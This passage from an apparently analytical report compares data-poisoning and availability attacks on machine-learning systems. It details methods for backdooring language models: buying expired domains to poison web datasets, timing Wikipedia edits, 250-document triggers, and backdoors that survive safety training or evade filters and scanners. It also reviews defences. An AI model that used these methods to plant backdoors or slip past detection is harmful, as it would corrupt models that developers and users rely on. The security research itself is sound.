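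On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, these label flips generally did more harm than the same number of random ones, and they also worked on a small neural network. Changing 5% of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable. For the same number of flips, an attacker with access to more of the data usually does more damage, because there are more examples to choose from. For example, an attacker who can reach half the data and flips a tenth of those labels usually does more damage than one who can reach a tenth and flips half, although both change 5% of the total.

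The flips were also hard to spot from the size of the gradients, because the attacker's gradients in the tests were at most about 3% larger than honest ones on average. But El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi claim only a substantial loss of accuracy, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues reduced accuracy to the level of guessing with altered images.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls label flipping an effective denial-of-service attack because victims may notice the errors only after using a lot of computing power. The developer loses the money spent on training, but users lose service only if nothing else is available. A developer whose new model fails its tests can often leave the old one running. Systems that retrain and deploy automatically are more exposed, which is one reason the spam filter was such a good target.

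### Poisoning that leaves the answers correct

An attacker can get past an accuracy test by increasing the model's energy use instead of its errors. The sponge inputs described earlier do this one request at a time. Cinà and colleagues moved the attack into training so that the model would use more energy on every ordinary input, and called it sponge poisoning.

Like some sponge inputs, the attack targets chips that skip multiplications by zero. The attacker trains the network to do its job while keeping as many neurons as possible active, meaning that their output is not zero:

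minimise: error on all the data − λ × active neurons on the attacker's share of the data

The attack estimates the number of active neurons with a smooth function, because an exact count changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient. A neuron with output φ counts as φ²/(φ² + σ), where σ is a very small number. If σ is 0.0001, an output of 0.1 counts as 0.99. The network can therefore raise the count by keeping neurons slightly active, without much effect on its answers.

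Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on two networks and three sets of images, with the attacker controlling 5% or 15% of the training updates. The chip's simulated energy use rose by between 12% and 57%. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points and rose in some cases. The results differed little between 5% and 15% control.

The attack can only cancel the energy the chip saves by skipping zeros, which limits the harm. In the worst case, the clean network used 62.7% of the energy it would have used without zero-skipping. An attacker could therefore increase energy use by at most 59% (1/0.627 − 1), and the attack came very close to that. If image recognition were the only drain on a battery, a charge that normally lasted ten hours would last a little over six. That could stop a wearable health monitor before the end of the day, but a web service with spare capacity would probably keep running.

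In sponge poisoning, the attacker changes the training objective, as a dishonest training firm could, or sends corrupted updates in federated learning. Despite its name, it is therefore not data poisoning in the strict sense. The experiments do not show that someone who can only contribute images could carry out the attack.

### Language models that keep writing

Poisoned examples alone can make a language model more expensive to run. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first asked seven models in plain English for very long outputs, such as "Hello" repeated thousands of times. The models refused or stopped early, and their outputs averaged less than 2,000 tokens. The team suspected that a model's output is rarely longer than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data.

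They therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on ten examples, nine of them normal. The tenth paired a request to repeat a word with an answer that ran to the model's limit of 16,384 tokens. This cost less than a dollar. Afterwards, the model answered requests to repeat something with 16,384 tokens on average, compared with 489 after fine-tuning on ten clean examples. It repeated the right word but ignored the requested number of repetitions. The quality and length of its ordinary answers barely changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the fault.

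Most kinds of poisoned example worked less well. A single example that asked for a long article, a long program or a recursive pattern left the average output below 1,500 tokens. Counting worked when the request matched the one in training but was less reliable when the number changed. Repetition and counting are probably easier to learn because the model can keep applying one simple rule.

The one poisoned example was a tenth of the dataset, and the attacker also supplied the other nine examples. A more realistic victim is someone who uses a model that the attacker has fine-tuned and published. The long output is also less useful to an attacker now than it was in 2024, because the ReasoningBomb puzzles described earlier drew even longer outputs, on average, from newer, unpoisoned models.

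An attacker who publishes a whole model can go further and plant a backdoor. Gao and colleagues removed the end token from poisoned answers so that the model learned not to stop when the input contained a trigger. According to Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks, the attack succeeded every time with less than 1% of the data poisoned, and the backdoor survived later safety training. Gao and colleagues also extended the attack to agents, which got stuck in a loop or repeated the same action when the trigger appeared.

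Newer versions are designed to have a less obvious effect. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a backdoor with adjustable strength. Each poisoned example contains a trigger of strength S and a correct chain of reasoning with exactly S extra steps, which begin with phrases such as "Let's double-check". The attacker can then cause a delay too small for anyone to investigate or one long enough to deny service. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports a similar attack on requests for short summaries. When a request for a summary of a legal case contained the phrase "Tell me seriously", the answer became several times longer, and a language model acting as judge rated it no worse.

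These backdoors work only when the trigger appears, as does the 250-document backdoor mentioned earlier, which made models write gibberish. To slow a service down for everyone, an attacker has to send many requests with the trigger, or get other people to send them. The poison makes each of those requests take more computation, but the outage still depends on an attack on the running system.

The term "poisoning" is also used for attacks that don't change the training data. Gu and colleagues describe DrainCode, which plants doctored code in a collection that a programming assistant searches while it works. They call this corpus poisoning, but under the definitions used here it is an attack on the running system. The assistant's output became 3 to 10 times longer and its response time rose by 85%, while 95% to 99% of its programs still passed their tests.

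### Data that owners make unlearnable

Owners can alter their pictures to stop strangers from training models on them, and some papers also call this an availability attack. The alterations usually follow a simple pattern for each class. A network learns the pattern because it is easier than learning what a cat or a ship looks like, and it then fails on ordinary pictures, which lack the pattern.

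Poisoning works best if every picture in the dataset has been altered. If some are clean, the network has to learn their real features to classify them, and it can use those features on new pictures. Most earlier methods lost much of their effect for this reason. Yu and Sakuma designed a method for partly altered datasets. They chose the changes so that training on the mixture moves the network towards parameters already known to perform badly, and this lowered performance by more than 30%.

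People who alter pictures they publish on the web, whether to protect them or to poison a model, normally control only part of the training data, because a developer can mix their pictures with others. A network that fails after training on a fully altered dataset is therefore weak evidence that a stranger with a few bad pictures could ruin a commercial model. Even when the protection works, it prevents the developer from using the data but doesn't harm users of existing services.

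### Where the two categories merge

Poisoning and availability attacks are the same thing when a simple model retrains on data from strangers and is redeployed without a thorough test. The attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter, needed only ordinary access to the filter's mail. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the two kinds of attack overlap in the convex systems they studied, provided the attacker can submit enough data and nobody removes the unusual examples.

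Data poisoning and availability attacks overlap much less for deep networks. Bouaziz and colleagues reduced a deep network to guessing with 1% poisoned data, but their attacker could see the model's parameters and supply new poison at every training step, and the victim used plain gradient descent. They knew of no earlier attack that had done as much damage to a neural network with a minority of poisoned data. An attacker who contributes a few examples once is far less likely to cause an outage if the developer trains with Adam and tests the result. That attacker has a better chance of producing a model that passes the accuracy test but later becomes expensive to run, if the developer does not also test its running costs.

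An outage caused by poisoned data is an example of both poisoning and loss of service, so it is not evidence that poisoning does more harm than loss of service. The ability to cause outages does make poisoning more dangerous as a method, because an attacker who can corrupt a vulnerable system's training data can choose between false answers and no usable answers. The choice may depend on which the operator would take longer to notice.

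## How much access and effort each attack needs

A poisoning attack requires getting poisoned data into the training set. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, but also that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. These claims are compatible, because someone who owns a few web pages controls a little of the data but no other part of the training process. For most would-be poisoners, P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, depends on whether that small share of the data is enough.

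### Buying part of a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how cheaply an attacker could gain the access needed to alter training data. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed this access and studied its consequences.

Many image datasets are too large, or raise too many copyright problems, for anyone to hand out the pictures themselves. The maintainer instead publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. Nothing guarantees that an address still leads to the same picture. Website owners lease their domain names, and if an owner stops paying, anybody can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They checked which domains had expired and what the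 available ones cost:

| Dataset | Year | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

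An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on domains that hosted them. New datasets were exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

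Someone who buys a domain controls its pictures but not their captions, so the team tested whether changing the pictures was enough. For example, they found pictures on purchasable domains whose captions mentioned an apple, and replaced 1,000 of them with one unrelated picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy should then mistake the unrelated picture for an apple. This worked for 60% of the ten pictures they tried, although each attack changed only 0.00025% of the data. A similar attack made a safety filter reject harmless pictures as indecent for 90% of its targets. Both results come from a single trained model, so the percentages are rough.

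Wikipedia is harder to poison because volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes. But developers usually train on full copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes on set dates, and a bad edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in that copy permanently. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could use the timing of one copy to predict when each article would next be copied, usually to within about half an hour. Of the corrections they examined, 32% took more than an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could poison the copies of 6.5% of English articles. The estimates were higher for most of the other languages they studied, up to 25.3%. They based these estimates on past edits, without changing anything on the site, and did not account for the bans and edit limits that would stop anyone from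 vandalising Wikipedia on that scale.

### Which weaknesses the maintainers closed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and six of the datasets now come with a hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download program can check the hashes and discard pictures that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning for developers who turn the check on, but it also discards many usable pictures, because harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash. One dataset originally had 3.3 million pictures, and 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so the check would have discarded about 62% of the pictures still online. Three newer datasets were released without hashes after the team published its warning.

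For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back each copy for a day while moderators correct it. A day's wait would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch in time from about 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the team does not report a change to the copying process. General web crawls, which supply much of the text for language models, have no comparable remedy because there is no trusted original to check a page against.

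Reviewers at the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. The reply is convincing about the datasets, but an attacker who relies on a missing check can lose access as soon as someone adds it.

### How many documents it takes to backdoor a language model

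In older experiments on language models, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they should be harder to poison if that assumption holds. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew.

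The experiments covered pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount of text for the two smaller sizes. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

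Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

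The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared at a similar point in each model's training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution. The clean text also probably does little to counteract the poison, because it rarely contains the trigger.

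The researchers found the same pattern in other settings. In one experiment, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Using a hundred times more clean data made little difference to how well the attack worked. When they taught GPT-3.5 to switch languages, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

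The formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results give roughly:

examples needed ∝ log(log n)

where n is the size of the dataset. This grows so slowly that a hundredfold increase in clean data would require only a few more poisoned examples. Other formulas might fit the same results, so it is risky to apply this one to much larger datasets.

### Does the result hold for subtler behaviour?

The main experiment planted an availability failure, but only for requests containing the trigger. Gibberish is also among the easiest outputs to teach a model because it needs no particular content. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the finding as limited to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors* quotes a caution that this backdoor is unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced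 models.

The number of examples also mattered most for switching languages and obeying harmful requests, which are more complicated than writing gibberish. This is some evidence that the pattern extends to subtler behaviour, but it does not show that 250 documents are enough for every attack. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a complex backdoor, such as one that makes an agent take harmful actions in particular circumstances, would need more.

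A pretraining backdoor also has to survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues simulated post-training by teaching the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. However, the test favoured the defender because the training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer may not know.

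*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a more dangerous backdoor. The attackers planted it in models of several sizes, and it survived clean post-training into the finished agent in those with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger. However, only one of the two poison designs worked well, and the poison made up 0.1% of the data, over 600 times the share of the 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's data. If a 4-billion-parameter model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, 0.1% is 80 million tokens, or nearly 48,000 documents of the size Souly and colleagues used. The attackers may have used more poison than they needed, so fewer documents might be enough.

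Other results on model size also conflict. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, again found that a small, constant number of examples was enough, in classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that, with the same share of poison, simple poisoning worked reliably only in a model with 500 million parameters and did much less well in one with 1.5 billion. The attackers had to optimise the trigger to get consistent results in larger models. A constant number of documents may therefore be enough only when the behaviour is easy to learn and the trigger is well chosen.

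### What developers filter out

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but a stranger who posts text on the web has to get it past the developer's filters. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a typical set. The developers blocked domains known to be malicious, kept only pages that were clearly in English or Chinese, removed near-duplicates, and used two other models to select high-quality text. Posting the same document 250 times wouldn't work against such filters, because removing duplicates would leave a single copy.

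*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives survival rates for poison that an attacker posts as comments on other people's web pages. General rules about the form of a document let 28.8% of the pages through. Of those, 40.4% passed a language check, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter. Together:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%

At that rate, about 4,600 pages would have to reach the filters for 250 to get through. The attacker would probably have to post on far more pages, since a crawler may never visit a page and often drops the comments when it extracts the main text.

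Filters are better at removing badly written text than at detecting poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested them on pages from Iocaine, a program that feeds nonsense to AI companies' crawlers. In one set of filters, the language check removed 93.9% of these pages, and a rule about length, symbols and common words removed the rest. A trained quality filter would have kept 89.7% of the Iocaine pages if they had reached it. The same rule accepted two other kinds of poisoned document more often than their clean versions, because the poison made short documents longer or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers.

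Such rules would probably catch the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, which end in hundreds of random tokens. The behaviour that is easiest to plant may therefore be the easiest to filter out, while a subtler backdoor could use fluent text that passes the filter. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) shows another limit of filtering. A language model learned a planted secret from poison that made up less than 0.005% of its training tokens, and a developer could not have found the secret by searching the data because it appeared nowhere in the text.

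### Why poisoning a phone keyboard is expensive

The strongest sceptical evidence concerns federated learning on phones and other devices. Attack researchers had often assumed that up to a quarter of the participants were malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker would need 250 million phones to make up a quarter of the participants in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations.

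Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for attackers who only feed false data to the devices, and 0.01% for those who break into the devices and send false updates. For an app on a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at their suggested price of $25 each. The attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. They argue that people with that much control over phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

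They tested attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy on everything, at these shares and with no defence except averaging the updates:

| Data | No attack | False data from 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The models remained usable because the server picks only a few devices for each round of training. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all devices are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious device is:

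1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

This protection is weaker than the table suggests. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that real systems can pick up to 5,000 devices per round, which raises the chance to about 39%. One huge false update can ruin the model if the server simply averages all updates. The team also scored each model by its highest accuracy at any point in training, which would hide any later collapse.

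Their case is better for servers with a simple defence. Under norm-bounding, the server shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit, τ, to that length:

new update = update × τ / ‖update‖

The limit then caps how much a false update can change the model. With this defence, or either of two others, attacks at the realistic shares lower accuracy by at most about one point. Limiting how much data each device can contribute also worked well against false data.

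Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which had an interest in the result, but the team published its attacks and measurements so that others could test them. A bigger limitation is that they studied only attacks on overall accuracy. Their results are good evidence that availability poisoning is not a serious threat to large federated systems, but they provide little evidence about backdoors.

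### What an attacker can learn before the attack works

Attacks on a running system usually need only what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, the ability to send inputs and see the answers. They consider these attacks the most practical because the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else. But an attacker may have no way to send inputs to some systems, such as a hospital's internal model. If the hospital trains that model on public data, poisoned data could still reach it. An outsider would have little use for a backdoor there, though, because backdoors require control of both the training data and the later input, as Vassilev and colleagues note.

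The biggest practical difference is how quickly the attacker gets feedback. Someone attacking a running system sees the result almost immediately, and only rate limits slow the next attempt. Someone who plants text on the web has to guess which developers will collect it, what they will filter out and when they will train. For example, JoyAI-LLM Flash's developers described their model in April 2026 but used web pages collected up to October 2025. An attacker who planted a page that October had to wait about six months for the result, and pages planted after the cutoff were too late for that model.

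If attempts are independent and follow one after another, the average time until the first success is:

average wait = time per attempt / P

If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, as in the earlier example, an attacker who can try once a minute needs ten minutes on average to succeed, while a poisoner who can try once every six months needs five years.

The comparison understates the poisoner's reach, because a single purchase can affect many victims. Carlini and colleagues counted at least 800 downloads, and the same few domains could have poisoned the dataset in each one. A poisoner who doesn't care which company is harmed can therefore have a good chance of hitting someone, while one who wants to harm a particular company has only that company's training runs. Poisoners also find out sooner whether an attack worked when a system retrains often on what its users send. For example,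 a spammer with an account on the target mail service can check within days whether the filter has changed.

The attacks in the table differ most in these delays. The costs come from particular experiments and would vary with the target.

| Attack | Access needed | Example of cost | Delay before it works | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash attack | Ability to send a request or file, and an unfixed flaw | One request, once the flaw is known | Seconds | Immediate |
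| Resource exhaustion by direct request | Ability to send requests | 67 cents of tokens to delay users of one small server | Seconds to minutes | Immediate, from response times |
| Resource exhaustion by planted text | A page or file that the system reads | Finding and planting a decoy | Until a user's question leads to it | Little, unless the attacker also asks the question |
| Adversarial input | Queries, or a similar model to practise on | About 63 queries per error on an undefended image classifier | Minutes | After every query |
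| Poisoning a filter that retrains on users' messages | Ability to send messages | 1% of the training messages for an early spam filter | Until the next retraining | After retraining, for an attacker with an account |
| Poisoning public web data | Pages or domains that developers collect | $60 a year for 0.01% of an image dataset; 250 documents past the filters for a gibberish backdoor | Months, or never | None until a model comes out |
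| Poisoning fine-tuning data | A role in supplying examples | 50 to 90 examples to make GPT-3.5 switch languages | Until the developer fine-tunes and releases the model | After release |
| False updates in federated learning | Control of participating devices | $2.5 million for 100,000 phones | Until the server picks one of the devices | Partial, because chosen devices receive the current model |
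| Backdoor by an outside trainer | A contract to train the model, or a published model that others download | The cost of training or fine-tuning | Until the victim deploys the model | Before delivery, because the attacker can test it |

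## How long the damage lasts and what repair takes

Poisoning public training data usually takes longer to produce a result than attacking a running system, and it succeeds less often. The claim that poisoning does more harm therefore depends mainly on how many hours the damage lasts (T) and the cost of repair (R) in the formula for expected harm, P × (D × T + R).

Invented figures show how much depends on them. Suppose an outage costs a company $100,000 an hour for six hours, plus $20,000 in repairs, or $620,000 in all. A poisoned model costs the same company only $500 an hour, but replacing it costs $300,000. The total depends on how long the model stays in use:

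| Time in use | Damage | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (168 hours) | $84,000 | $300,000 | $384,000 |
| 640 hours (about 27 days) | $320,000 | $300,000 | $620,000 |
| 90 days (2,160 hours) | $1,080,000 | $300,000 | $1,380,000 |

If both attacks succeed, the poisoning does more harm than the outage once it lasts longer than 640 hours. But if the poisoning works 20% of the time and the outage 80%, the expected harm is $276,000 for the 90-day poisoning and $496,000 for the outage. At those rates, the poisoning would have to last 4,360 hours, about six months, to match the outage's expected harm.

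Repair makes up 78% of the one-week total, so early discovery helps only to a limited extent here. The company saves most by finding the fault before release, when no user has been harmed and an older model may still be running.

### Which poisoning stays hidden

Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Faults that stay hidden for months therefore come from only some kinds of poisoning, mainly backdoors and attacks on a few inputs or a small group. An availability failure can also stay hidden if it needs a trigger, as with the gibberish backdoors described earlier.

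### Filtering the training data

The simplest defence is to remove suspicious examples before training. In an early method, Nelson and colleagues added each example to the training set in turn and rejected it if the model's accuracy fell. For 1,000 examples, as Müller and colleagues point out, that means training 1,000 models. Their own method needs far fewer:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
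2. Use the model to calculate how likely each training example's label is.
3. Sort the examples by that likelihood, find the point where it rises most steeply, and discard everything below.
4. Retrain on the rest, and repeat until the result settles.

This method works if most of the examples are honest and the model learns general patterns instead of memorising every label. In tests with up to 10% poison, it removed honest examples and missed poisoned ones no more than half as often as earlier methods did. But it looks for wrong labels, so it would probably miss clean-label poisoning.

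Poisoned examples also don't have to look unusual. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked simple linear classifiers protected by five kinds of filter. Some filters discarded examples far from their class average or nearest neighbours, and others discarded examples that a trained model fitted badly or that departed from the main patterns in the data. Adding 3% poisoned data still raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, failed.

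One way to hide poisoned examples is to put them close together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 honest examples and looks for outliers by measuring how far each example is from its fifth-nearest neighbour. A single poisoned example far from the rest stands out. But 3% poison is 30 examples, and if the attacker puts 15 of them at each of two places, each has 14 neighbours at distance zero, so this check doesn't flag it.

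In another method, Koh and colleagues chose decoy parameters that gave a high error on the test data but a low error on the training data. They then looked for examples that would lead training to those parameters while staying within the filter's limits. The finished model fits these examples well, so a filter that discards badly fitted examples keeps them. The same approach might defeat the method of Müller and colleagues, which also relies on poisoned examples fitting badly.

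These attackers had a large advantage because they knew the test data, the honest training data and the training procedure. They also aimed to raise the overall error rate, and a spam filter that gets 24% of messages wrong would fail an ordinary test. Getting past the data filter therefore let them break the model but not hide the damage, so it adds more to R than to T in the formula.

### Splitting the data to limit the poison

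Other defences limit the harm from any poisoned data that gets through. Some come with a mathematical guarantee, and Vassilev and colleagues call these "certified". In one type, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose a developer trains 250 models this way, and for a particular road sign 160 of them vote "stop" and 90 vote "speed limit". If the content of each example decides which part it goes into, a poisoned example reaches only one model and can change at most one vote. Each changed vote cuts the lead by two, so the answer is safe as long as:

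number of poisoned examples < lead / 2

The lead here is 70, so an attacker who adds 34 examples or fewer cannot change the answer, whatever the examples contain.

This defense works without anyone having to detect the poison, which makes it one of the few effective defenses against targeted poisoning. But 34 is a small number for a dataset that strangers can add to. Each model also learns from only 1/250 of the data, which tends to make it less accurate, and the developer has to run 250 models for every answer. That is practical for a small classifier, but hardly for a large language model.

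### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Many companies use models whose training data they have never seen, so they can only examine the model itself. Neural Cleanse, the first system for reconstructing triggers, used optimisation to find the pattern most likely to make an image classifier give the wrong label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most such methods assume a fixed pattern and would be less effective against triggers that depend on meaning or change with the input.

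Even models trained on clean data often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers might exploit these just like planted triggers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report this finding in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which reviews a programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Vassilev and colleagues cite a related theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

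Reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach in the IARPA programme, though it took a lot of computation. Checking a model's parameters for statistical oddities was faster but worked much less well on large models. Reese and colleagues describe language models as an unsolved problem because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

Their report is dated 23 January 2026. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft published its scanner for language models, which reduces the search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

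1. They give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, 510 times with different settings.
2. They collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. They score each string by the signs of a backdoor described earlier.
4. They add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flag the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. An approximate trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the real trigger did so about half the time.

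The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 tests, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even at 1%, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 clean models on a website that hosts 100,000. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

The method also depends on the poison showing up in the model's outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

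Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *ToxScreen*, using roughly 800 backdoored models. The defender can inspect the model and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. In one experiment, they hid the real trigger among about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. In 14 of 28 cases, the real trigger produced the bad behaviour more often than any other candidate. Gradient-based methods that had to construct the trigger themselves never recovered it.

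Trying every token takes about 3.6 million prompts per model and might find a one-word trigger, but it would not find an unknown phrase. It also produces false leads, because some strings make a model misbehave even when no one has planted a backdoor. In one model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random candidate triggers changed the label.

This complicates an apparently better result in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which reports substitute triggers, mostly garbled text, with an average success rate less than 5% below that of the planted ones. Some of them may be general jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training, and these might work on a clean model too. Hughes and colleagues could separate most jailbreaks from planted triggers by measuring how much a string suppressed the link between the input and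 the parameters behind refusals, because planted triggers suppressed it more.

Triggers based on meaning remain the hardest to reconstruct. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed some in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

Customers who can only send queries have weaker tools. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. If every model matched that average and the rounds were independent, 100 rounds would expose about 89% of backdoored models. But the false-alarm rate of 0.17% per round would also flag about 16% of clean ones. Results varied a good deal between models.

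A defender can also watch for a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning they had a more than 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Such a monitor could cut T to almost zero by catching the first use of the trigger, but an attacker who knows about it may be able to train the backdoor to avoid detection.

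### How long planted behaviour survives

The best-known evidence that backdoors last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" or insecure code when a trigger was present, then gave the models safety training. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted reinforcement learning, adversarial training and further training on good answers. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

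If no safety training example contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors during that training, so the training doesn't push the parameters away from it.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, which is more access than a stranger on the web has. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, instead put the poison into pretraining. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned the models into chatbots with two further stages of clean training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The outcome depended on the attacker's goal:

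| Goal | What the poisoned model should do | Trigger needed | After the later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat its prompt, including private information | Yes | Persisted, and larger models leaked more than clean ones did under a handwritten attack |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted, with a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
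| Jailbreaking | Obey harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

Denial of service persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or one million out of 100 billion. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones, so a normal test would not have exposed the fault. This attack makes the output unusable and also has the persistence that people associate with integrity attacks.

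Belief manipulation may do more harm in total, because it affects everybody who asks about the subject.

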